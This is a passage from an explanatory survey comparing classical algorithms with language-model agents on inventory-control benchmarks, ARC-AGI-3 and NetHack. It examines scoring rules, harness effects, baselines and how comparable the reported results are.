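The benefit of combining a language model with the rule varied by model. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.459 alone and 0.514 when it revised the rule's orders, but GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 in all three arrangements. The three models tested are all small and fast, and each got one call per period and could not run code. A late-2026 agent that could write its own forecasting program might do much better.

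### A stronger rule from the same history

Liu and colleagues at the online retailer JD.com built a better classical controller for InventoryBench. It runs several simple forecasts and weights them by recent accuracy. It then simulates sales until the new order would arrive and calculates the likely shortage at that point. For problems with lost orders, it tries several ordering rules on the same simulated futures.

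This controller scored 0.618 without a language model, while the best published method that used one scored 0.538. The original rule was therefore a weak baseline.

The comparison has two flaws. Liu and colleagues tuned the numerical settings on separate problems, but they made two design choices after seeing information from the test problems. The controller may also have had better information about lost orders. It calculates losses from the benchmark's in-transit total, which Liu and colleagues say excludes lost orders. In an example from Baek and colleagues, the total still included them, so Gemini had to infer from overdue deliveries that only 390 of 936 units were on the way. But the controller also led on the problems without lost orders, scoring 0.695 against 0.631 for the best model-based method.

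Liu and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggest improvements before the test, which raised the score to 0.631. They also let the same model adjust each order within limits on 124 of the problems. The adjustments clearly helped in one of six categories, fashion products with lost orders, and clearly hurt in another, fashion products with a four-week delay.

### Estimated and known demand

A base-stock rule needs the mean and spread of demand. If the experimenter supplies the true figures, the rule has an advantage over a model that has to estimate them. In the newsvendor example, a seller who estimates both from five past demands has an average cost of about 86, which is 13% more than that of a seller who knows them. With 20 past demands, the difference is only 3%. The advantage is therefore large in short games, and it lasts when demand keeps changing.

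In a fair comparison, the rule estimates demand from the same history as the language model, as it does in both Baek and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. Barati and Hu (2026), in *gym-invmgmt*, label their policies by the information they can use. "Blind" policies use past demand, "informed" ones can also use the demand model, and an oracle is given future demand. Demand information particularly helped rules that depend on the spread of demand and stochastic programming, which optimises over many possible futures.

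Experimenters can also give both the language models and the classical policies full information. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) gives language models the complete mathematical description of a problem, has them write reusable ordering rules, and compares those rules with base-stock and other standard policies.

How a base-stock rule's target is set can reverse its ranking against language-model methods. Liu and colleagues tested a rule with one constant target per problem, chosen in hindsight. It scored 0.589, more than any of the nine published methods that use a language model. The rule that had to estimate its target scored 0.445, less than all nine. A target chosen in hindsight contains more information than the true demand distribution, because it is fitted to the demands and lost orders that actually occurred.

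### Product descriptions

The best argument for using a language model is that it can read text that a formula can't, such as news or a product description. In InventoryBench, the models were given the date and a description of each fashion product, while the rule used neither. In one case, Gemini predicted that swimwear would sell well in spring and badly in November.

On the fashion products without lost orders, Gemini alone scored 0.488 and the rule 0.486, while the rule with Gemini's forecast scored 0.537. These scores do not show how much the descriptions helped, because Gemini may have improved the forecasts just by detecting changes in sales.

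Liu and colleagues tested this more directly. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each description and draw up a seasonal sales curve for the year, then ran the controller with and without these curves. The curves raised the average score on fashion products by 0.018. As expected, the gain was larger with a four-week delay (0.025) than with immediate delivery (0.005), because a longer delay requires a forecast further ahead.

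So having the model read the descriptions helped modestly. A retailer could also derive seasonal curves from earlier sales of similar products, but the experiment did not include that alternative. Neither study gave the models news reports, so neither tested whether news would help.

### Larger models and hidden disruptions

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 as managers of an electronics importer. Each model played the same 50 seeds, in episodes of 26 weeks. Demand, supplier reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of a canal all changed over time, and the models saw them only through noisy weekly reports. Sea freight cost $4 per unit and took three weeks, while air freight cost $15 per unit and took one week. Each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

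A score of 0 matches a base-stock rule whose target stays fixed regardless of warning signs. A score of 1 matches a planner that receives the same reports as the model and uses Bayes' rule to track the hidden conditions. The planner also has the true probabilities behind these conditions, while the model gets only a description in words. A score below 1 could therefore reflect missing information as well as bad decisions.

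The four models scored between −0.23 and 0.62, and two of them did worse than the base-stock rule. The records of these two suggest that they spent more on protection than it was worth. They ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had correctly identified a disruption. Missed disruptions do not explain their low scores, because all four models identified 84% to 88% of disruptions, typically within a week, and these two were slightly faster than the others.

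This result is more striking because of how Deb and Krishnan chose the seeds. They discarded candidates on which the base-stock rule and the planner had nearly the same cost, and they favoured episodes with several disruptions at once. These choices removed many situations where ignoring the warning signs does little harm.

### When the agent must act to learn

InventoryBench shows the agent each period's full demand, even when stock runs out. A real retailer often sees only its sales, so it may have to order extra stock to learn how much customers want. In that setting, as in a bandit problem, the agent's action determines what it learns.

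Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, built three business tasks of this kind, each lasting 100 periods:

- **Procurement:** the agent buys bundles of products within a budget and learns how good each purchase plan was, but not the formula behind the score.
- **Scheduling:** the agent assigns workers to tasks without knowing their preferences and is told about one or more problems with each assignment.
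- **Pricing:** the agent sets prices and sees the resulting sales and profits, while market conditions change in a regular pattern.

Fish and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all now old models, on 12 randomly generated problems at each of three difficulty levels. The agents could look up past results and keep notes between periods. Performance on the easiest level varied but was often substantial. On the two harder levels, no model came close to the maximum, and some scored near the minimum.

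In procurement and scheduling, only the best or final answer counts, so an agent loses nothing by experimenting early. In pricing, the agent has to do well repeatedly after an initial learning period.

The scores measure how close each agent came to the best possible action, which no agent could know at the start. They do not show whether a simple search would have done as well in 100 attempts. In procurement, such a search could change one item in the purchase plan at a time and keep changes that raise the score. In scheduling, it could fix one reported problem per period.

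## ARC-AGI-3 and graph search

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short video games in which the player has to discover the controls and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built the games to measure how efficiently people and machines learn an unfamiliar task. The best language models scored below 1% when the full set came out in March 2026 and nearly 100% six months later. In a 2025 preview, simple search programs completed more levels than the language models, but the preview used different games and scoring.

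### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Language models are told that they are playing a game and that the goal is to win, but they are not given the rules. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine new mechanics with earlier ones.

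*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes one game, ft09. Clicking on certain squares changes them to the next colour in a fixed order. A level ends when each of these squares has the colour that a neighbouring goal square specifies for it. In later levels, a click can also change nearby squares. The player has to work out these rules by clicking.

Most screens show the whole board, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The player therefore knows most of the current state but not the transition and reward tables, T and R. But the last level of one preview game, ls20, limits the player's view, and some games have internal phases that the current screen does not reveal. Courtis and colleagues handle these phases by adding the relevant history to the state, which works because the games involve no chance.

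### How the graph explorer works

Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, wrote an explorer that uses no language model and needs no training. It builds a graph in which each node is a screen and each link is an action that led from one screen to another:

1. **Segmenting:** It divides the screen into connected patches of a single colour. In games with clicks, it chooses among patches instead of 4,096 separate cells.
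2. **Masking:** It hides the parts that look like a status bar. This bar counts the steps left before the level restarts, so without the mask the same board would look new after every move.
3. **Hashing:** It converts the masked image into a short code. Two screens with the same code count as the same state.
4. **Ranking:** It sorts the patches into five priority tiers by size, shape and colour. Patches that look like buttons come first, and probable status bars come last.
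5. **Choosing:** If the current state has an untried action in the tiers allowed so far, it tries one at random. Otherwise it heads for the nearest state that has one, along the shortest known path. If it can't reach any such state, it allows the next tier.

This is frontier exploration on a graph of screens. The frontier is the set of states with untried actions. Because the games are deterministic, one trial shows what an action does in a given state.

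The explorer doesn't generalise from one state to another. Suppose a level has ten switches, each of which turns its own light on or off. A person can understand this after about ten presses. The explorer treats each of the 1,024 patterns of lights as a separate state with ten actions to try, which makes 10,240 state-action pairs. With 20 switches, there are about 21 million pairs. Rudakov and colleagues report this kind of difficulty from level 6 of ft09 and level 3 of ls20, which have too many states to search.

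### Results on the preview games

The foundation held its preview competition in the summer of 2025 with three public and three hidden games, which had 52 levels in total. Each entry had eight hours to play the hidden games at up to ten steps per second, which allows 96,000 steps per game.

Rudakov and colleagues ran their explorer in full five times, and it solved a median of 30 levels, 16 of them in the hidden games. With a cap of 4,000 interactions per game, it solved 19. In the official evaluation, it solved only 12 hidden levels because of a bug. When an action restarted the game, the explorer did not mark that action as tried, so it could choose it again and again.

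With the 4,000 cap, an agent that clicked on random patches solved as many levels as the full explorer on vc33 (five) and ft09 (two), so not all of the explorer's success came from the graph.

The competition's winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, did not use a language model either. It used a small neural network that learned during play which actions change the screen, so that the agent could favour those. In vc33 it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it learned where to click.

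### Was the GPT-4.1 system worse than random play?

Rudakov and colleagues also compared their explorer with the competition's best language-model entry, in which GPT-4.1 wrote Python code to play the games. Each step had to wait for the model, so the system managed only about 4,000 interactions per game. The explorer's cap is based on this figure. On the hidden games, the capped explorer solved ten levels, random play six and the GPT-4.1 system five. Rudakov and colleagues conclude that the language-model method underperformed even a random policy.

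The evidence that GPT-4.1 does worse than random play is weak. GPT-4.1 finished one level behind, but the figure for random play is the median of five runs, while GPT-4.1's is a single official result. The researchers did not repeat that run because of the cost. Levels come in a fixed order, so an agent that gets stuck early loses every later level of that game, and bad luck can easily lower a single run's total by more than one level. A system exactly as good as random play would often finish a level behind it in a single run.

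The GPT-4.1 system had no clear advantage over random play in the number of levels solved. The explorer's lead of ten to five is more convincing, although it depends on the same single run.

The ranking also depends on the metric. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives official results for the hidden games, including a score that compares each agent's number of actions with that of people:

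| Entry | Method | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | State graph with a small learned model | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Graph explorer | State graph with fixed rules | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | GPT-4.1 writing code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

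The explorer solved more than twice as many levels as the GPT-4.1 system but scored less than half as much. Tomas Engine solved one level in 79 actions and scored slightly higher than the explorer. The table does not include plain random play, so it can't show whether the GPT-4.1 system was more efficient than random play.

### Screening levels against random play

ARC Prize concluded from the preview that random search could solve some games too easily, so it tested the launch games with random players. These players were not supposed to solve any level in a run of up to 50,000 steps, and every level after the introductory one had to remain unsolved in a run of a million steps. Another program built a graph of states and actions, much like the explorer's, and used it to estimate the chance that a random policy would solve a level. The foundation's limit for that chance was 1 in 10,000.

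The limit apparently does not apply to introductory levels, which are easy by design. In the first level of ls20, the chance is 1 in 355.

This screening removes levels that an agent can solve by luck, but a systematic search may still solve the remaining ones quickly. Suppose a level has four buttons and the player must make seven correct presses in a row. A wrong press sends the player back to the start, and the screen shows the player's progress. A random player succeeds in 1 of 16,384 attempts, so the level passes the screening. Random play takes about 22,000 presses on average to solve it. The graph explorer has only seven states with four actions each to test, so it needs at most 91 presses, including those that retrace its progress after a mistake.

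Because of the screening, a near-zero score for random play on the launch set is partly a result of how the foundation chose the levels.

### A score relative to people

The foundation changed the scoring as well. The score for a completed level is

(human actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap of 115%. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent gets 1%. Without the square it would get 10%. An agent that uses twice as many actions as a person gets 25%.

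Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the total weight of the completed levels, so an agent that finishes only the first three gets at most 6/15, or 40%. The total score is the average over all games.

The human baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. It was originally the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original baseline made the score too sensitive to luck, because one early choice could prevent a player from matching it.

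The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two people completed each one. Even on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. A model that scores 100% therefore does considerably better than a typical participant.

### A correction or a preference against search?

Comparing agents with people corrects a flaw in scoring by levels completed. In the preview, an agent could make 96,000 moves in a game that people finish in a few hundred, so a level count rewards fast play as well as learning. It also ignores the resources each action uses, which can be substantial for a robot or a laboratory.

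Squaring efficiency is harder to justify as a correction. Suppose one agent completes all five levels of a game but takes twice as many actions as people need, while another plays the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck. With the square, the first agent scores 25% and the second 40%. Without it, the first would score 50% and the second would still score 40%. The foundation squares efficiency because it considers a linear score too generous to inefficient play. That is a defensible choice about what to measure, but it reverses the ranking of these two agents.

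The score does not penalise all search. In the lock example, people would also have to try the keys one by one, so the explorer would lose little. It would lose a lot in the ten-switch example, where people can generalise after a few presses. The score also counts only actions in the game, so an agent can search through millions of possible moves in its own simulation without penalty.

In official runs of language models, the foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, to save money. It considers the effect negligible, since an agent that slow would get at most 4% for the level. But the stopped agent also cannot play the later levels, which carry more weight, so a slow start could lower its score by much more than 4%.

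The number of solved levels and the computing cost are more useful than this score to someone who can easily restart a simulated puzzle. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, cost about $340 per game in its best official run with one harness and about $470 in its best run with another. The foundation paid human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

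When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best listed model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score had reached 7.78% by July, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter. All of these scores are from the same 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to the companies' models.

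The standard harness lets a model pass visible notes from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Across six levels of reasoning effort, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter.

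OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level of the game cd82 beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The official scores were thus low partly because the harness discarded the models' reasoning. Both results are valid for the conditions they describe, whether this kind of memory belongs to the model or to the harness.

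With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so its success did not come from trying more actions. The graph explorer cannot save actions in a comparable way, because it has to try actions that a player who understood the rules would skip.

### One harness, two opposite results

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that lets the model run Python code on its history. In BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

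In the foundation's own example, a harness produced almost the largest possible gain in TR87 and none in BP35. Both games were new, since the researchers had built their harnesses with ls20, ft09 and vc33. The TR87 result is at odds with the foundation's conclusion that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games, though two games are too few to tell how often a harness helps. BP35 also seems to be unusually hard, since only 2 of 14 people completed it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87.

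The foundation also takes the TR87 result as evidence that reading the screen is not what limits the models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues the opposite. In the first level of ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without success when it saw the screen as a grid of numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions when it saw an image, and six when it also had a description of the objects and could run code. Banwait ran each condition once, so the exact counts are unreliable, but the difference between failure and six actions is large. The two positions are still compatible, because a model that can run code can write its own program to read the screen.

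### Search inside a model of the game

Many of the most successful systems still use search, but they first have a language model write a program that simulates the game. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the agent writes one function that extracts the important features from the screen and another that predicts the effect of an action. It compares each prediction with what happens and corrects the program when they differ. Once it judges the program reliable, it uses the program to search for a solution without making moves in the real game. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without this harness and 85.1% with it.

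The program can include only mechanics that the agent has discovered. The system built by Courtis and colleagues therefore maintains a belief about the rules, based on counts of the effects observed for each combination of object type, action and situation. Suppose "move right" has moved the player six times and failed twice. With one imaginary observation added to each outcome, the estimated probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, giving an uncertainty of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a deterministic game, mixed results mean that some relevant condition is missing. If both failures happened next to a wall, the system separates those cases from the ones in open cells. The uncertainty falls to 0.54 for open cells and 0.81 beside walls, and what remains is due only to the small number of trials. The system then directs the agent to combinations that have rarely been tried or whose effects it can't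 yet predict.

With Claude Opus 4.8, the full system completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4%. Without the counts, it completed 12 and scored 58.2%. Occasional random exploration did not make up for the missing counts and often made the results worse. This is one of the few tests on ARC-AGI-3 in which researchers added a classical component to a language-model agent and measured the difference on the same games.

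The public set no longer separates the best systems. NVIDIA (2026) reports 100% for Claude Opus 5 in its AVO agent system, compared with about 30% for the model alone, and *Tycho* (2026) reports 100% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. However, developers can study the public games while they design their systems. To illustrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves.

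### Search methods on the launch games

Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, hosts a separate contest on hidden launch games. Each entry can run for up to nine hours on one GPU with no internet access, so it can't call a commercial model.

The clearest attempt at classical search on ARC-AGI-3 is the entry described in *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026), which runs a breadth-first search for up to 180 seconds per level and falls back on a heuristic planner if that fails. It scored 0.30%. Liew interprets the reported 0.30 as 30%, but the leading entry in June scored 1.21 on the same leaderboard, and since no total can exceed 100%, the figures must be percentages.

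Liew also claims that simple strategies, such as a single click or one repeated key, can beat all 25 public games. A bug in the game software that recorded some crashes as wins explains at least part of this. One click can't complete the nine levels of BP35, for example. The claim is not good evidence that the launch games are easy to search.

All three winners of the June milestone used language models, according to ARC Prize. Tufa Labs, which also made StochasticGoose, won first place with The Duck, in which a small open-weight model writes and runs Python. The lab found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance. Reki, which came second, kept a classical component. Its fallback clicks favour small, rare-coloured, button-like shapes, much like the graph explorer's priority tiers, and it stops clicking on types of object that never respond.

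Banwait's system, Sarbloh, reached 16.53% later in the year. It uses ordinary code to find objects and geometric relations on the screen, then gives a description to a language model. Banwait attributes its lead over The Duck to better perception, but Sarbloh also uses a newer language model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of perception. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the final competition in December with 72.56%.

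### Which scores are comparable

Scores for ARC-AGI-3 come from four different sets of games:

| Games | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview: 3 hidden games | StochasticGoose | 12.58% |
| | GPT-4.1 system | 8.04% |
| | Graph explorer | 3.64% |
| Launch: 25 public games | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 13.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* | 85.1% |
| Launch: 55 semi-private games | Opus 4.6, standard harness | 0.50% |
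| | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Launch: hidden Kaggle games | Liew's search | 0.30% |
| | The Duck | 1.21% |
| | Sarbloh | 16.53% |
| | Tufa Labs, final entry | 72.56% |

Scores are comparable only within each group. Tufa Labs' score fell from 12.58% in the preview to 1.21% with The Duck because the later games are harder and the scoring is different. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones under official testing, so even the two launch sets differ in difficulty. Within the Kaggle group, scores from during the competition may cover only some of the hidden games, so they are only roughly comparable with the final result.

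Five of the six preview games reappear by name in the public launch set, but at least four of them now have fewer levels. The explorer's score of 30 out of 52 levels therefore can't serve as a baseline for the launch games.

Rudakov and colleagues published their results before the launch set existed. Their code is public, so running it on the 25 public games would be simple, but the official score would probably be a poor measure of its performance. If the explorer completed the first two levels of a seven-level game using ten times as many actions as people, it would score about 0.1% for that game, while random play might complete no levels and score 0%. A useful comparison would also report the number of levels completed within a fixed number of actions, as they did with their cap of 4,000.

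## NetHack bots and language models

A player who fails a level in ARC-AGI-3 can restart it, and the same actions will have the same effects. In NetHack, a computer game first released in 1987, chance affects almost every fight, and a player whose character dies has to start again in a new world.

In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon of about 50 levels, drawn in text characters, to find the Amulet of Yendor at the bottom. The player must then carry it back to the top, cross several more levels and offer it at the right altar. Players call this ascending. Very few bots written by programmers could ascend, but those few could do it before any language model could.

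### Hidden information and permanent death

*diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) describes NetHack as a POMDP because the player can't see unvisited parts of a level and because the outcome of an action is partly random. The game also generates a new dungeon for each game, so a map from one is useless in the next.

Items are another source of uncertainty. A player may find a wand without knowing what it does, or a suit of armour without knowing whether it is cursed. Experienced players narrow down the possibilities from indirect evidence, such as the price a shopkeeper asks or what happens when they try to write on the floor with a wand. The rules are public, but the game has hundreds of types of monsters and objects, and many players study guides or the source code to learn them.

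Because death in NetHack is permanent, small risks add up, and an agent can make good decisions nearly all the time and still almost never win. Suppose a game takes 37,000 turns. A player with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on each turn would survive to the end in only 2.5% of games. Reducing the risk to 1 in 100,000 would raise that to 69%.

### How AutoAscend switches between strategies

AutoAscend is a hand-written bot that won the main NetHack competition for AI systems in 2021. Its programmers explain how it works in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022).

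One part of the program reads the screen and keeps records of every level it has visited, including items, shops, where the stairs lead and how often it has searched each tile. The other part chooses actions, using many strategies that each handle one job and conditions that let one strategy interrupt another. For example, the combat strategy interrupts exploration when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat if the character is badly hurt.

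In its combat strategy, the bot chooses among 34 actions. It can move, hit, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth", a word that keeps many monsters away. A hand-written formula scores each action, and the bot takes the one with the highest score. Like the greedy rule in Battleship, this method doesn't plan a sequence of moves.

Food has its own short list of rules:

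1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
2. If there are none, eat stored rations when hungry.
3. As a last resort, pray when fainting from hunger, but wait at least 500 turns between prayers.

AutoAscend's long-term plan is also simple. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024), the bot stays on the first dungeon level until its character reaches experience level 8, then descends quickly. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) found two distinct patterns in a sample of 3,402 games. In some games AutoAscend spent a very long time on the first level and never went much further, and in others it descended quickly, sometimes as far as level 11. The first group presumably includes many characters that died before they were strong enough to leave.

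### The 2021 challenge

The challenge at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, received 631 submissions. The organisers ranked them by wins, then by median score, and tested each finalist's submissions on up to 4,096 games each. The starting character changed from game to game, so a bot could not specialise in an easy one such as the Valkyrie, a strong fighter.

No bot came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. Symbolic bots, which follow hand-written rules, took the top three places. AutoAscend's median was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category. Piterbarg and colleagues report that symbolic agents scored more than four times as high as neural agents.

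The best "neural" entry was a hybrid. It used a trained network for fighting, while hand-written rules decided when to fight and handled everything else. The result therefore compares a largely hand-written bot with an entirely hand-written one, although it is often read as a defeat of deep reinforcement learning by hand-written rules.

Learning agents also had trouble with the interface. The ICLR blog post *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* explains that many of them could not properly see an open menu, or even tell that one was open. AutoAscend had code for reading menus. Some of its lead may therefore come from better access to the game rather than better decisions.

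### Why score and progress rank agents differently

NetHack awards points for killing monsters and collecting gold, among other things. New monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can earn points indefinitely without going deeper. ICLR Blogposts point out that an agent that perfectly maximised its score would never finish the game. Many human experts instead avoid killing monsters, because gaining experience makes stronger ones appear.

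Hambro and colleagues report that a player can win NetHack with as few as 12,200 points, although the average winning score is 6.98 million. They also report that about one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000 without winning, so a ranking by score would place those losing games above some winning ones.

Ranking bots by median score also encouraged teams to favor consistent scores over occasional high ones. Suppose one bot scores 5,000 in every game, while another scores 1,000 in 60% of games and 30,000 in the rest. The second bot averages 12,600 but ranks lower because its median is only 1,000. Some teams in the challenge kept their characters on the upper levels, where weak characters survive longer. This probably contributed to the many deaths from hunger, because a character that doesn't explore runs out of food.

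BALROG, a set of games released in 2024 to test language models, measures progress differently. For the *NetHack Learning Environment*, its designers used records of human games to estimate the chance that a player wins after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level. An agent's progress is the higher of the two estimates, with the start counted as 0% and a win as 100%.

A progress score of 2% therefore means that about 2% of people who got that far went on to win. It doesn't measure how much of the game the agent completed or the agent's own chance of winning. People who reach level 10 have usually collected good equipment on the way, but an agent that runs down the stairs without any gets the same credit, so the progress measure can favour agents that descend recklessly. Game score instead favours those that stay on easy levels.

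ICLR Blogposts suggest counting the new tiles an agent sees. This count can't grow forever, and agents trained to increase it went deeper into the dungeon. But it also rewards exploring areas that a good player would skip.

### Language models on the progress scale

The best language model in BALROG's original results, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progress over five seeds, with a standard error of 0.40. GPT-4o averaged 0.37% with a standard error of 0.37. With five runs, the mean and standard error can be equal only if exactly one run scored above zero, so GPT-4o's average comes from a single game. Several other models scored zero in all five runs. All these models were very weak players, and the results can't be used to reliably rank those below o1-preview.

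Newer models have done better with help from hand-written code. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested 14 models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5. In one condition, the model chose single commands such as a step north. In another, it chose from 78 skills, which are short programs for jobs such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. In a third, it could use both. These are averages over the 14 models:

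| Available actions | Progress | Game score | Deepest level | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands | 0.69% | 84 | 1.19 | $4.35 |
| Skills and single commands | 1.88% | 291 | 2.79 | $1.36 |
| Skills only | 1.98% | 318 | 2.88 | $0.59 |

Skills nearly tripled progress and cut the cost by 86%, because the model no longer had to choose every step. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games with skills and 3% without them. Single commands were still useful as a backup. When Cupiał and colleagues removed some of the skills, performance generally fell less for agents that could also use single commands.

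The skills resemble AutoAscend's strategies, except that a language model decides when to use them. The experiment measures how much the skills help a model. To measure how much the model contributes, it would also need a simple program that chooses from the same skills. Jeurissen and colleagues built such a program for their own agent, NetPlay. It checks seven rules in order, starting with closing any open menu, fighting nearby monsters and healing when health falls below 60%.

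Researchers also compared NetPlay directly with AutoAscend. NetPlay used GPT-4 Turbo to choose skills, including AutoAscend's own method for exploring a level. The researchers ran NetPlay for 20 games without strategic advice and AutoAscend for 100, all as a Valkyrie, and AutoAscend did far better. NetPlay was good at following detailed instructions but struggled when told only to win. Its memory was also limited to 500 tokens, a few hundred words, a severe handicap in such a long game.

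Newer models can be compared with AutoAscend only indirectly, because Hambro and colleagues report its results as game scores and dungeon levels, not on BALROG's progress scale. Its median score of 5,300 is about 17 times the average of 318 that the 14 models reached with skills, even though AutoAscend had to play every type of character. This suggests the bot was still well ahead of most of these models. But the average includes some very small models, and AutoAscend's programmers were competing for points.

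### Bots that won

At least two bots had won NetHack by 2020, although ICLR Blogposts state that no non-human agent ever has. NetHackWiki lists BotHack as the first bot to win. The bot doesn't depend on any changes to the game, so it can play on public servers like a human player (krajj7, *BotHack*).

The other bot, which its makers describe in *SWAGGINZZZ*, won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers. A computer produces such numbers with a formula that has an internal state, and anyone who works out that state can calculate what will come next, including whether a blow will hit. The bot used a cluster of computers to do this. It won in 2,087 turns and just over seven minutes of real time, after a person had played the first six minutes to find a fountain.

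The win was real, but we can learn little from it about how to act under uncertainty, because the bot had removed much of the uncertainty. In this respect it was close to a full-information oracle. The game's developers soon blocked the method. Hambro and colleagues note that earlier bots often relied on bugs or weaknesses in old versions of the game, and they knew of no bot that had won version 3.6.6, which the challenge used.

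### GPT-6 Astra's win

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports the first known win by a language-model agent. On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won as a dwarven Valkyrie after 37,140 turns on a public server. This was the agent's third attempt, and it had come close to winning on its first.

Kenny, a blogger who had never won NetHack, had built a harness by hand and described the results in *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?* in January. Several models struggled, and he believed at the time that winning would take a carefully designed interface. For the September games, Astra wrote the whole harness, and Kenny did not read the code. The agent played through a terminal, could send several actions at once, used small programs for tedious tasks, and kept notes in files. It also had access to the game's source code.

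The winning system thus combined a language model with ordinary code, as in the experiments of Cupiał and colleagues, but this time the model had written the code. Access to NetHack's source code distinguishes Astra from models that play with only a short prompt, but not from AutoAscend, whose programmers also used the source code, for example to calculate damage.

A single NetHack win is strong evidence that this system could play the entire game. Luck helps, but a player without skill has practically no chance of surviving tens of thousands of turns and completing all the necessary steps. In a bandit game, by contrast, a poor policy can easily earn a high reward in one run by luck.

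The observed record doesn't show how often the system would win, because it fits win rates of both 5% and 70% reasonably well. A system that wins 5% of its games has a 14% chance of at least one win in three attempts, and one that wins 70% has a 9% chance of losing the first two.

"One in three" is also likely to overstate the win rate if the attempts stopped because the agent had won. Suppose an agent wins 10% of its games, and many experimenters each let it play until its first win. If each then estimates the win rate as one divided by the number of attempts, their estimates will average about 26%. Publicity adds to the bias because a first win attracts far more attention than another loss. And if Astra improved its harness or notes between games, the three attempts weren't repetitions of the same experiment.

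Even so, three games are enough to suggest that Astra's system is better at winning than AutoAscend was. NetHack has 13 character types, so a test of 4,096 games in the 2021 challenge included roughly 300 Valkyries, none of which won. A bot that won 1% of its Valkyrie games would have a 95% chance of at least one win in 300 games, but only a 3% chance in three games. The main reservation is that AutoAscend's programmers designed it to score points under competition rules. A hand-written bot designed only to win might do better, as BotHack's success on an older version of NetHack suggests.

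### Finding a winning path

In November 2026 the software-testing company Antithesis reported a much higher success rate in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026). The company said its system finds a path to victory within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, with a median time of under two minutes on the seeds it solves. By contrast, Ryan and colleagues attribute earlier wins by bots and by Astra partly to lucky seeds and easy characters.

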